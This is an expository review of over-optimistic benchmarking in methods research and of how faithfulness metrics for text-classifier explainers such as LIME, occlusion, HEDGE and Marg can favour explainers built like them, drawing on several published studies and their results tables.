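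In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a real benchmark of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients on 18 datasets. They combined nine selections of datasets, two metrics, four ways of filling in missing results and four ways of combining results across datasets, giving 288 defensible analyses. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one analysis, and four others ranked second at best. The remaining method, which uses no information about the individual patient, ranked third at best. Ten of the 13 methods also came last or tied for last in at least one analysis.

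An author is unlikely to run all 288 analyses to find a flattering one, so Nießl and colleagues imitated an author who goes through the four choices one at a time and keeps whichever option is best for a favoured method. Eight of the 13 methods reached the best rank they had in any of the 288 analyses, and three more finished one rank below it. Eleven of the 13 needed at most two changes to the original design.

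The rankings moved this much even though all 288 analyses reuse results from the same benchmark and are therefore far from independent. The rankings were not arbitrary, however, since one method came first or second in about half of the analyses. The choices of metric and datasets affected the rankings most, and these are also two of the main choices in a test of explainers.

### What later tests found in other fields

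For *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) searched seven leading journals from 2010 to 2012 for papers on classification methods and found 55 that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none of the 43 concluded that the new method was worse than existing ones. The other twelve only compared existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

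This pattern is weaker evidence of biased testing than it may seem. Only slightly more than a third of the 43 papers claimed that the new method was generally more accurate. The rest said that it was about as accurate as its rivals, in many cases with some other advantage such as speed. Selective publication could also produce the pattern without any biased testing, because researchers rarely write up ideas that fail. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that try the same useless idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets lucky, and one adjusts the method until it beats its rivals, so readers see what look like two independent successes.

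Their remedy was the neutral comparison, which they defined by three conditions: the comparison itself is the main purpose of the paper, the authors are reasonably neutral, and they choose the metrics, methods and datasets rationally. In 2017 Boulesteix and colleagues defined neutral authors as those who have no preference for any of the methods and, as a group, have about equal experience with each. They admitted that this is very difficult to achieve in practice.

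The survey could not show that any of the 43 claims was wrong. That required checking how the same methods did in later papers, as Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) did in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*. They studied methods for cleaning up the raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA at about 450,000 sites. They collected pairs of methods that had been compared first by the newer method's inventors and later by other researchers, and counted how often the newer method won in each kind of comparison. The later researchers may have been introducing a method of their own, but they had no stake in which method of the pair did better.

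| Unit of comparison | Wins for the newer method in the paper introducing it | Wins for the newer method in later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers (19 pairs) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate experiments within papers (28 pairs) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

With ties counted as half a win, new methods would win about 50% of neutral comparisons if they were no better than old ones. They won 64.3%, so there was real progress, but their margin above 50% was only about a third of the margin in the papers that introduced them.

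Both columns contain the same pairs, so the gap can't be due to one group of papers looking at stronger methods. But pairs that later researchers tested more often count for more in the neutral column, which could shift the figures somewhat. One person extracted the results and knew which group each paper belonged to. The count also leaves out the size of each win, and Buchka and colleagues could not calculate confidence intervals because the comparisons depend on one another. The drop of 30 percentage points is therefore a rough estimate for one narrow field.

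More recent evidence comes from research on SMOTE, a popular technique with many published variants that creates artificial examples of a rare class so that a classifier can learn it better. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) audited a hand-picked collection of 76 papers on learning from rare classes. Sixty-nine of the papers propose a new method, and in 68 of those the authors rank their own method first overall, although 41 of the 68 mention some exception. A method that leads in one study ranks below the newly proposed method in every later study that includes it. The only study to report no advantage for its own method is also the only one with a plan registered in advance.

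The audit also found that in 35 of the 71 studies with experiments, the authors chose the final version of their method, or how many artificial examples to create, by looking at results on the data they then used to evaluate it. Only nine studies kept tuning and evaluation separate. In one case, the authors picked the best of 294 configurations for their own method and the best of two for SMOTE. Significance tests do not correct for this, because researchers run them on the same results that guided the choice.

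Intharah and colleagues compared these claims with an independent benchmark of 85 such techniques on 104 datasets. The benchmark used the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each of four types of classifier, the best technique beat plain SMOTE by 0.003 to 0.009.

### Why methods do worse in other people's tests

A method can disappoint in later tests for reasons other than selection by its authors. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tried to separate the causes by testing each of two methods for the same task with the datasets, competing methods and metrics that the other's inventors had chosen. They did this for two tasks: grouping cancer patients by molecular data, and finding genes whose activity differs between two conditions.

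| Method and task | In its own inventors' tests | In the other inventors' tests |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus, cancer groups | Clearly ahead of three rivals | No longer ahead; among the three worst on one survival measure |
| NEMO, cancer groups | Ahead overall | Still ahead of the same three rivals |
| SFMEB, gene activity | First in 13 of 15 settings | Behind every rival in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg, gene activity | Good, but fails in some settings | Behind every rival in 10 of 15 settings |

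Three of the four methods did worse in the other inventors' tests. Nießl and colleagues then swapped the datasets, competing methods and metrics one at a time, and the datasets made the most difference. For PINSPlus this is surprising, because both teams had taken the same kinds of data from the same public source. PINSPlus's tests had included all ten cancer types in NEMO's tests, and PINSPlus had found groups with significantly different survival for nine of them. The teams had prepared the data differently, which seems to explain most of the change. NEMO, the one method that did not do worse, was also the only one whose inventors had reused the design of an earlier benchmark.

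Four methods are far too few to estimate a rate, and Nießl and colleagues chose them partly because their inventors had published working code. The experiment is more useful for the causes it suggests. Authors may choose a test that suits their method, or improve the method on the same datasets they use to test it. Both are forms of selection. But later researchers may also set the method up badly because they know it less well, or apply it to a kind of problem it was not meant for, and neither requires any favouritism by the inventors. So part of the gap that Buchka and colleagues measured may come from later researchers' inexperience with the methods, although users often lack the inventors' experience too.

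Mistakes can also work against the inventors. SFMEB's inventors used software that sometimes returned one minus the correct AUC. The error affected only the rival methods' scores and could only raise them. With the correct values, SFMEB led by more than its inventors had claimed.

### Whether explainers follow the same pattern

Buchka and colleagues checked whether the wins claimed in papers that introduce a method recur in later papers, but nobody appears to have done this for explainers. The closest evidence is a single case involving LICO, a training method meant to improve both image classifiers and the explanations of their decisions. Fletcher, van der Klis and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility study of "LICO"*. They could not reproduce most of the results and found no consistent improvement in the explanations, though one case cannot show how common such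 failures are.

The argument therefore applies to explainers only if its premises hold for them, and the first clearly does. Researchers can compare a prediction of survival with what happened to the patient, but to test an explainer they have to choose a stand-in for the truth, and each stand-in has its own settings. For text, *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) warns that different ways of altering the words can give different results. In tests on vision models, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) finds that the ranking of explainers changes with the metric. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that moving the cut-off between important and unimportant parts of an image can reverse a ranking.

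For an author to gain by choosing among tests, rankings must also vary from one test to another. For images, they do. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) reports tests of eight explainers on six types of model and four datasets, in which different settings could produce different rankings. However, rankings were remarkably stable across copies of a model saved at different points in the same training run, so testing on several such copies adds little to testing on one.

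It is harder to tell how often explainer authors make their choices after seeing results and leave out what failed. Nobody seems to have audited their papers as Intharah and colleagues audited the SMOTE papers, and a finished paper rarely shows what its authors tried and dropped. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that demonstrations of explainers often consist of a few examples, so the choice of examples may strongly influence the conclusion. The five recent papers on text explainers all claim some advantage, as nearly all the SMOTE papers do. But some of them also include unfavourable results, such as AGF's on Yelp, so their authors did not remove every result that went against them.

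Differences in expertise probably affect comparisons of explainers too. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey in which 28% of 43 respondents said it was unclear how to choose an explanation method's parameters. This should hurt LIME more than occlusion, because LIME has several settings.

This evidence makes it likely that papers introducing explainers overstate the explainers' advantage on average, but it does not show by how much. The drop of 30 percentage points for DNA chips is not a reliable correction to the win rate of new explainers. The bias could be larger for explainers, since their authors have more freedom in choosing a metric, or smaller, since some explainers leave little room for tuning.

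Luck also explains narrow leads much better than wide ones. Contrast-CAT's average lead of 0.156 in AOPC over four datasets would take a lot of luck. But most of that lead comes from its deletion filter, which is fitted to nearly the same metric as AOPC. Such an advantage would persist if neutral researchers repeated the test on new datasets, as long as they also used AOPC.

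## Metrics that favour explainers built like them

Even without any filter or training, an explainer can gain an advantage like Contrast-CAT's because it alters texts the same way the metric does.

A perturbation metric favours explainers built like it because it is itself a kind of explainer. If r, the set of top-scored words, contains a single word, comprehensiveness deletes that word and records f(x) − f(x without the word), which is the word's occlusion score. An explainer therefore does best on this test when its top word is the one with the highest occlusion score. If r contains more words, the metric computes an occlusion score for the whole group. A good result shows that the explainer agrees with occlusion of groups of words, but concluding that it is faithful requires a further argument.

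Completeness is a more obviously circular metric. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers also use it to evaluate explainers, by checking whether the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Explainers designed to satisfy completeness, such as integrated gradients, pass automatically. An explainer that assigned the whole difference to one randomly chosen word would also pass.

### Three explainers, each first under a different metric

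In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues tested how much metrics favour explainers built like them. They trained a BERT classifier on film-review sentences from SST-2, reaching 86.4% accuracy, and applied three explainers to it that alter texts in different ways.

One was occlusion by deletion, which many papers call leave-one-out.

Another was Marg, which Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, designed to avoid unnatural texts. Their example is "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier labels positive with probability 0.979. If a padding token replaces the second comma, the probability falls to 0.890, although a comma should hardly matter. Marg instead asks BERT which words could fill the gap, runs the classifier with each candidate w in place of word i, and averages the outputs:

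average output = Σ p(w | rest of the text) · f(x with w in place of word i)

The score is the log-odds of the original output minus the log-odds of this average.

The last was HEDGE, from *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020). HEDGE splits a text into smaller and smaller phrases, each time cutting where the two sides interact least. To score a phrase, it replaces all the other words with padding tokens, then subtracts the probability of the most likely other class from that of the predicted class. The smallest phrases are single words, so a word's score depends on the classifier's output for that word alone.

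For the toy review "A great, superb film", occlusion and Marg both give every word zero, because either "great" or "superb" is enough to keep the output at 0.9 when the other is removed or replaced. HEDGE gives "great" and "superb" 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 each, and the other two words zero.

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE with AOPC, deleting the top-scored words. Kim and colleagues tested Marg with a metric they introduced in the same paper. It replaces top-scored words with words sampled from BERT and measures the area under the curve (AUC) of the classifier's probability. The area is smaller if the probability falls sooner. Both teams changed up to 20% of the words. Ju and colleagues later ran both metrics, swapped their perturbations, and then added a pair of metrics designed to suit HEDGE.

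| Words that the metric changes | Change | Measure | Occlusion | HEDGE | Marg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scored | Deletion | AOPC, higher is better | **0.541** | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| Top-scored | Deletion | AUC, lower is better | **0.526** | 0.638 | 0.588 |
| Top-scored | Replacement by BERT | AOPC, higher is better | 0.378 | 0.324 | **0.391** |
| Top-scored | Replacement by BERT | AUC, lower is better | 0.666 | 0.702 | **0.617** |
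| Low-scored | Padding | AOPC, higher is better | 0.935 | **0.978** | 0.928 |
| Low-scored | Padding | AUC, higher is better | 0.896 | **0.984** | 0.874 |

Occlusion and Marg each come first under the perturbation most like their own. On both measures, Occlusion wins when the metric deletes words, and Marg wins when the metric replaces them using BERT. HEDGE comes last in all four comparisons.

HEDGE won where the metric both padded words instead of deleting or replacing them and altered the low-scored words instead of the top-scored ones. (The last two rows presumably record the probability that remains, since a large fall would be a bad result there.) Together these changes make the metric very similar to HEDGE, which keeps a phrase and pads the rest. But the experiment does not show that padding alone would have put HEDGE first.

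The HEDGE paper used deletion, a metric that isn't built like HEDGE and should suit occlusion. It still reported that HEDGE beat occlusion by 0.479 to 0.464 on a BERT classifier for the same kind of sentences. In Ju and colleagues' test, occlusion won by 0.541 to 0.466. HEDGE's score was nearly the same in both tests, so the reversal came mostly from occlusion's higher score.

### Repeating the test with other explainers and data

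Kim and colleagues compared Marg with two versions of occlusion, which replace a word with a padding token or an "unknown word" token. Marg had the best (lowest) AUC, 0.497, compared with 0.528 and 0.517 for the occlusion methods. Their comparison did not include plain deletion. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) added it and tested all four explainers on SST-2 and on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may imply or contradict the other.

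| Dataset and metric (AUC, lower is better) | Marg | Occlusion, padding token | Occlusion, unknown-word token | Occlusion, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, deletion | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | **0.424** |
| SST-2, replacement by BERT | **0.492** | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, deletion | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | **0.251** |
| e-SNLI, replacement by BERT | **0.282** | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

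Marg goes from first to last on both datasets when the metric switches from replacement to deletion. Pham and colleagues then compared Marg with occlusion by deletion on four more tests and found no evidence that Marg was better. In two of them, they removed or replaced the top-scored words, trained new classifiers on the altered texts and measured how much accuracy fell. Marg had no significant advantage even when BERT supplied the replacements. In the other two, they compared the scores with words that people had marked and checked whether the scores changed when the classifier's last layer was randomized.

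Marg also gives near-zero scores to words that BERT can predict almost with certainty from context, even if the classifier relies heavily on them. In "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" with probability 0.9997, so Marg's average is almost entirely the classifier's output for the original text. The score for "hot" stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's last layer three times. A metric that fills gaps with BERT's top suggestion is likely to miss this flaw, because it would tend to put "hot" back too.

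The choice of perturbation can change which explainer scores better, even when neither explainer alters texts. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention weights and gradients on seven language models and four datasets. They kept the top-scored 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. For each explanation, they counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than 50 random selections of the same size. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention beat the random selections 86% of the time under deletion but only 43% under replacement, while gradients beat them about 84% of the time under deletion and 83% under replacement.

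That was the largest gap they found. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching the perturbation moved attention's figure across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in only five. The direction of the effect also varied. On long IMDB reviews, replacement usually gave higher figures than deletion, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves an especially unnatural text. The choice of perturbation can therefore reverse a result, but it often leaves the overall conclusion unchanged.

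### Why the best explainer depends on the replacement value

The dependence appears even in a linear model, where every feature's effect is easy to calculate. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, analysed the Deletion metric used for images, which replaces the top-scored pixels first and gives a better result the more quickly the output falls. Let the model be

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

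If the metric sets feature i to zero, the output falls by wᵢxᵢ, so the best ranking puts the largest wᵢxᵢ first. Occlusion, gradient times input, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline all produce this ranking. But if the metric subtracts random noise with an average of ½, the output falls by wᵢ/2 on average, and the plain gradient produces the best ranking.

For example, if two features have weights 3 and 1 and values 1 and 5, setting each to zero lowers the output by 3 and 5, so the second feature matters more. Subtracting the noise instead lowers the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first matters more.

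Picard and colleagues state their gradient result for a metric that adds noise between 0 and 1. That seems to be a mistake, because adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the gradient's ranking would get the worst Deletion score. The result holds if the noise is subtracted. In both cases, the best ranking depends on wᵢ, not on wᵢxᵢ.

Their experiments covered only images, using ImageNet photographs and two kinds of classifier, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. They tried 11 replacement values, or baselines, including black, the average colour and several kinds of noise. The ranking of explainers under Deletion depended heavily on the baseline. Rankings were more stable under Insertion, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the top-scored pixels first. However, about 80% of the Insertion score came from images very unlike the training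 data, so the stability may largely reflect how the classifier handles such images.

Picard and colleagues also found that the baselines that removed the most information tended to produce the least natural images. Using another model to fill the gaps does not solve this trade-off. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, the other model will fill a gap in the background with more snow and leave the evidence in place. Marg has the same problem with "hot air balloons", so the trade-off probably exists for text too, although these experiments did not test it.

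### Searching for the explanation with the best score

If a metric measures the quality of an explanation, a researcher could skip LIME and SHAP and search directly for the explanation with the best value. Zhou and Shah pursue this idea and say that an explanation solves a metric for a given text if no other explanation gets a better value. A metric-solving explainer returns such an explanation for every text.

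Occlusion already solves two metrics. One is decision flip by most informative token, which removes the top-scored word and checks whether the predicted class changes. With two classes, the decision flips when the predicted class's probability falls below ½. Occlusion gives its top score to the word whose removal lowers that probability most. If removing this word does not flip the decision, removing any other single word will not flip it either, so no explainer can do better. (The proof needs two classes. With three, removing a different word might cause a smaller fall but shift all the lost probability to one rival class, which could then win.)

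The other metric, deletion rank correlation, removes each word on its own, records the fall in probability, and computes the rank correlation between these falls and the explainer's scores. Occlusion scores are those same falls, so the correlation is 1 for any classifier. Occlusion's perfect result is therefore no evidence that it is faithful.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to solve because they involve removing or keeping many words. Zhou and Shah search for the ranking that maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every number of words from none to all. When r contains the words ranked so far, each step contributes

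[f(x) − f(x without r)] − [f(x) − f(r alone)] = f(r alone) − f(x without r)

A sentence of 19 words has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ possible rankings, far too many to try. But each step's contribution depends only on which words are in r, so it is possible to build a good ranking one word at a time with a beam search:

1. Try each word in first place and compute its contribution.
2. Keep the best 100 partial rankings, or all of them if there are fewer.
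3. Extend each one with every remaining word, add the new contribution to its total, and again keep the best 100.
4. Repeat until every word has a place, then take the ranking with the highest total.
5. Turn the ranking into scores from n down to 1, then shift them all by the same amount so that as many as possible have the same sign as the word's occlusion score.

In the toy review, putting "great" first contributes 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, while putting "film" first contributes 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. Adding "superb" after "great" contributes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while adding "film" contributes 0. The search therefore puts "great" and "superb" in the top two places, whereas occlusion gives all four words the same score.

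Beam search can miss the best ranking, because a partial ranking it discards early might have led to a higher total. But it did well when Zhou and Shah compared it with six other ways of scoring words, one of them random, on a RoBERTa classifier of sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) | Decisions flipped by removing the top word (higher is better) | Share of words removed before a flip (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) |
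|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | **0.740** | **0.020** | **0.720** | 25.0% | **25.2%** | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | **26.4%** | 40.6% | **1.000** |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 |
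| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

As expected, beam search scores best on the metrics it optimizes. It took 4.37 seconds per explanation, against 4.75 for LIME, its closest rival. A version that keeps only one partial ranking at each step took 0.38 seconds and still scored higher than LIME on the difference, at 0.697 against 0.649.

Beam search's results on the other metrics are more interesting, because a search could exploit the formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency without finding the words that matter. Beam search needs to remove the smallest share of words to flip a decision, and it comes close to occlusion at flipping decisions by removing one word. It does less well on deletion rank correlation, where no method can score higher than occlusion and LIME also outperforms beam search.

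Random scores came first on another metric, insertion rank correlation. This metric adds words from the lowest-scored to the highest and rewards a steady rise in the probability of the predicted class. A good explainer gives its lowest scores to words that count against the prediction. Adding those words first makes the probability fall before it rises, so the metric penalizes the explainer for ranking them correctly.

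Zhou and Shah also checked whether beam search was exploiting oddities in how the classifier responded to particular fragments. They added random noise to each explainer's ranking, reasoning that a ranking built on such oddities should quickly lose its advantage. Beam search's comprehensiveness score worsened slightly faster than the others' but was still the best at the highest noise level.

They make the converse claim too: for any explainer, there is a metric on which it wins. Let d(x) be the scores that the explainer gives for text x, and let e be the scores under test. Then define

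m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖

which is minus the distance between the two sets of scores. The explainer d gets 0, the highest possible value, and any explainer that gives different scores gets less. Zhou and Shah admit that choosing LIME as d and then declaring LIME the winner would look circular. Yet using deletion rank correlation to judge occlusion is circular in much the same way, though less obviously so.

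### Two opposite recommendations

Both papers show that the choice of metric can decide which explainer ranks first, but they draw opposite conclusions. Ju and colleagues advise against using perturbation metrics to compare explainers, because nobody can show that one way of altering texts is the faithful one. Zhou and Shah recommend that practitioners use the beam search.

Ju and colleagues' conclusion assumes that a metric's results depend mainly on how closely it resembles each explainer. Their own results fit this, but Zhou and Shah's are harder to reconcile with it. Occlusion and comprehensiveness both delete words, yet occlusion does worse on comprehensiveness than LIME and SHAP. This may be because LIME and SHAP, like the metric, remove many words at once. But that doesn't explain why integrated gradients, which never deletes a word, also scores slightly higher than occlusion (0.525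 to 0.509). All the explainers also beat random scores by a clear margin. So resemblance matters, but it does not determine every result. Ju and colleagues' objection is most convincing when two explainers remove words differently and one has a narrow lead.

In their recommendation, Zhou and Shah assume that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are worth maximizing. If so, it is hard to see why anyone would use an explainer that scores lower and takes longer, but otherwise the beam search's high scores are no reason to use it. The results on other metrics give the recommendation some support, because they suggest that the search did not just exploit one formula. But those metrics also involve deleting words and measuring the same classifier's output, so the results cannot show that deletion is a good way to measure importance.

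More independent evidence comes from tests in which Zhou and Shah altered the training data so that they knew which words the classifier should rely on. An explainer cannot directly optimize its score on such a test because it is not given the right answer. The beam search was best or joint best at finding these words in three of six set-ups, but SHAP or LIME beat it in the other three. It won outright in only one set-up, where a sentence had been added only to texts of one class. Zhou and Shah attribute this win to the match between the set-up and the metrics that the search optimizes, since removing the added sentence turns a text of one class into a text of the other.

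Another reason for doubt is that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how a classifier handles fragments that it may never receive in normal use. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a classifier's scores on both metrics without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. The higher scores must therefore have come from the classifier's behaviour on the fragments. A search that maximizes these scores relies on the same behaviour.

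Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) propose a compromise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They also search for explanations with good comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but they first train the classifier on both ordinary texts and copies with most of their words removed. They argue that without this training, the classifier's outputs for shortened texts depend partly on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. The extra training lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets.

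When every method was limited to the same amount of computation, only the study's own search algorithm consistently beat random search; LIME, Anchors and integrated gradients did not. This supports Zhou and Shah's view that anyone who wants high scores on these metrics should search directly for explanations that achieve them. The extra training also makes the scores easier to trust, but it produces a different classifier, so it does not help explain one already in use.

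## Whether faithfulness metrics can rank explainers

Chan and colleagues ran four explainers on one sentence, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", and ranked the results with two standard metrics. All four explained the same classifier, a small neural network trained on film reviews.

| Explainer | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by decision flip by fraction of tokens |
|---|---|---|
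| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 4 |
| Plain gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |

The two metrics agree about the gradient explainers but rank LIME and occlusion in opposite orders. Anyone choosing between LIME and occlusion would need to know which metric to trust, but neither can be checked because nobody knows how the network reached its decision.

Researchers can check a faithfulness metric against known right answers only where they have planted those answers in the training data. As a partial substitute, Chan and colleagues proposed testing whether a metric ranks real explainers above random scores. Random scores have nothing to do with the classifier, so they should come near the bottom of any scale of faithfulness.

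### Telling an explainer from random scores

The diagnosticity of a metric F is the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations, u and v, of the same prediction:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Estimating it directly would take pairs whose correct order is certain. Chan and colleagues settle for pairs in which u is more faithful with a probability above 1 − ε, and prove that this changes the result by at most ε. Pairs in the wrong order make up at most a share ε of the total, so they cannot move the metric's overall win rate by more than that. The estimate then takes four steps:

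1. Pick a text at random from the test set.
2. Explain the prediction with one of six explainers, also picked at random: LIME, occlusion, and the plain gradient and integrated gradients with either the mean or the L2 norm.
3. Make a rival explanation by giving every token a random score between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the metric for both and record whether the real explainer wins.

Chan and colleagues did this 8,000 times for each combination of three datasets (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, IMDB and AG News) and two classifiers (BERT and a convolutional network, or CNN). They tested the four metrics described earlier and two others. Importance correlation removes each word on its own and correlates the resulting drops in probability with the words' scores. Monotonicity adds words from lowest-scored to highest-scored and correlates the probability after each step with the score of the word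 just added.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Importance correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip by fraction of tokens | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip by most informative token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

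Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have high diagnosticity and need few runs. The last metric looks far worse than a coin toss mostly because ties count as failures. Removing one word rarely changes the decision, so both explanations usually score 0 and tie. If an explainer won 8% of pairs, lost 3% and tied the rest, splitting the ties evenly would give 52.5%. The other decision-flip metric is affected by class bias. If a classifier outputs "positive" even for an empty text, removing words from a positive review may never flip the decision, however good the explanation is.

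### What diagnosticity leaves open

A metric that distinguishes explainers from random scores may still rank the explainers in the wrong order. Suppose that explainer A has a true faithfulness of 0.8, explainer B 0.7 and random scores 0.1, and that a metric adds 0.2 to B's score because the metric alters texts the way B does. The metric then gives A 0.8, B 0.9 and random scores 0.1. Its diagnosticity against random scores is 100%, yet it ranks B above A every time.

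A metric could even rank LIME above random scores without querying the classifier. Counting the adjectives among the top-scored words would probably do this on most film reviews, because sentiment classifiers tend to rely on adjectives, but the count would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

A diagnosticity of 75% is poor for checking a single explanation, since random scores would beat the real explainer's one time in four. It could be enough for comparing averages over a dataset. If the errors on different texts were independent, a majority vote over 25 texts would favour the real explainer 99.7% of the time. But a bonus like B's does not average out, because it shifts every result in the same direction. Bias is therefore the main risk in ranking explainers over a whole dataset, and a comparison with random scores can easily miss it.

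Chan and colleagues also assume, but do not measure, that real explainers nearly always beat random scores. If the random scores were better in one pair in ten, each metric's diagnosticity could be off by up to ten percentage points. On BERT, the top five metrics are within ten points of one another.

### Later versions of the test

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, applied the same test to modified metrics. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the scores only to select the top words, so two explainers that pick the same words get the same result even if they weight them differently. The soft versions of these metrics instead set part of every token's embedding to zero. If aᵢ is the token's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, soft sufficiency keeps each number in the embedding with probability aᵢ, and soft comprehensiveness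 keeps it with probability 1 − aᵢ. A token with a score of 0.9 therefore keeps about 90% of its embedding under soft sufficiency and loses about 90% under soft comprehensiveness.

Across four datasets and five explainers, the soft version raised the average diagnosticity of comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529 and that of sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462. These are clear improvements, but the best figure is barely above one half. The ordinary metrics also did far worse than in Chan and colleagues' test. For BERT on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 0.409, compared with 0.754 in their test.

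Two differences in set-up might explain the drop. Zhao and Aletras used only explainers based on attention, gradients or activations, leaving out LIME and occlusion, which delete words much as the metrics do. They also replaced negative changes in probability with zero, which can create ties.

When an explainer does not beat random scores on a metric, the metric may be poor or the explainer may be little better than random. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input, beat random scores in 56.1% of cases under soft comprehensiveness, the highest rate of the five explainers, but in only 37.2% under ordinary comprehensiveness. Zhao and Aletras use such win rates to rank the explainers by faithfulness. They cannot also use them to validate the metrics without assuming something about how faithful the explainers are.

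In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replace the random explanation with a sensible one that belongs to a different model. They study the written explanations that language models give for their answers, not attribution scores. They edit a language model in two ways, so that both versions give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version should say no because she is a researcher, and the other no because she is a lawyer. Each explanation is faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other. Causal diagnosticity is the share of such pairs in which a metric, applied to one version, rates that version's own explanation as more faithful.

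None of the seven metrics tested scored significantly above 0.5 on all four tasks with both language models. The most reliable one, which checks whether paraphrasing the model's reasoning changes its answer, scored above 0.5 in all eight cases, but significantly so in only five. Another, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.824 with the model Qwen and 0.280 with Gemma on fact-checking questions.

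Failed edits could explain some low scores, because the test assumes that each edit changed the model's belief as intended. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether each model's own explanation was more predictable to it than the other one. This was true less than half the time on the analogy task but nearly always on fact-checking, so failed edits probably don't explain Gemma's score of 0.280.

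These results do not show how well comprehensiveness would work on a text classifier. The test is still a better example of how to judge metrics than a comparison with random scores, because it uses two plausible explanations, only one of which fits the model.

### Texts unlike the training data

Deleting "great" and "superb" from "A great, superb film" leaves "A, film", which is unlikely to appear in a classifier's training data. The classifier's output may fall because those words were evidence for its prediction, or because it responds erratically to strange texts, and the metric measures only the combined effect. This is the unfamiliar-input problem, which most papers call the out-of-distribution problem.

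The problem arises only when the text is unfamiliar to the classifier, whether or not it looks odd to people. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction and argues that the evaluation should not be affected by whether a text looks like nonsense to a human reader. The problem may not cancel out even when every explainer is tested on the same classifier and removes the same number of words, because one explainer may remove a whole phrase and leave a readable sentence while another removes scattered words and leaves fragments.

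Zhao and Aletras designed their soft metrics partly to reduce this problem. They note that soft masking is a special case of dropout, a common training technique that randomly sets some of a network's numbers to zero. A classifier trained with dropout may therefore cope with light soft masking. But an embedding with 90% of its numbers set to zero corresponds to no word, and the classifier is unlikely to have seen anything like it either.

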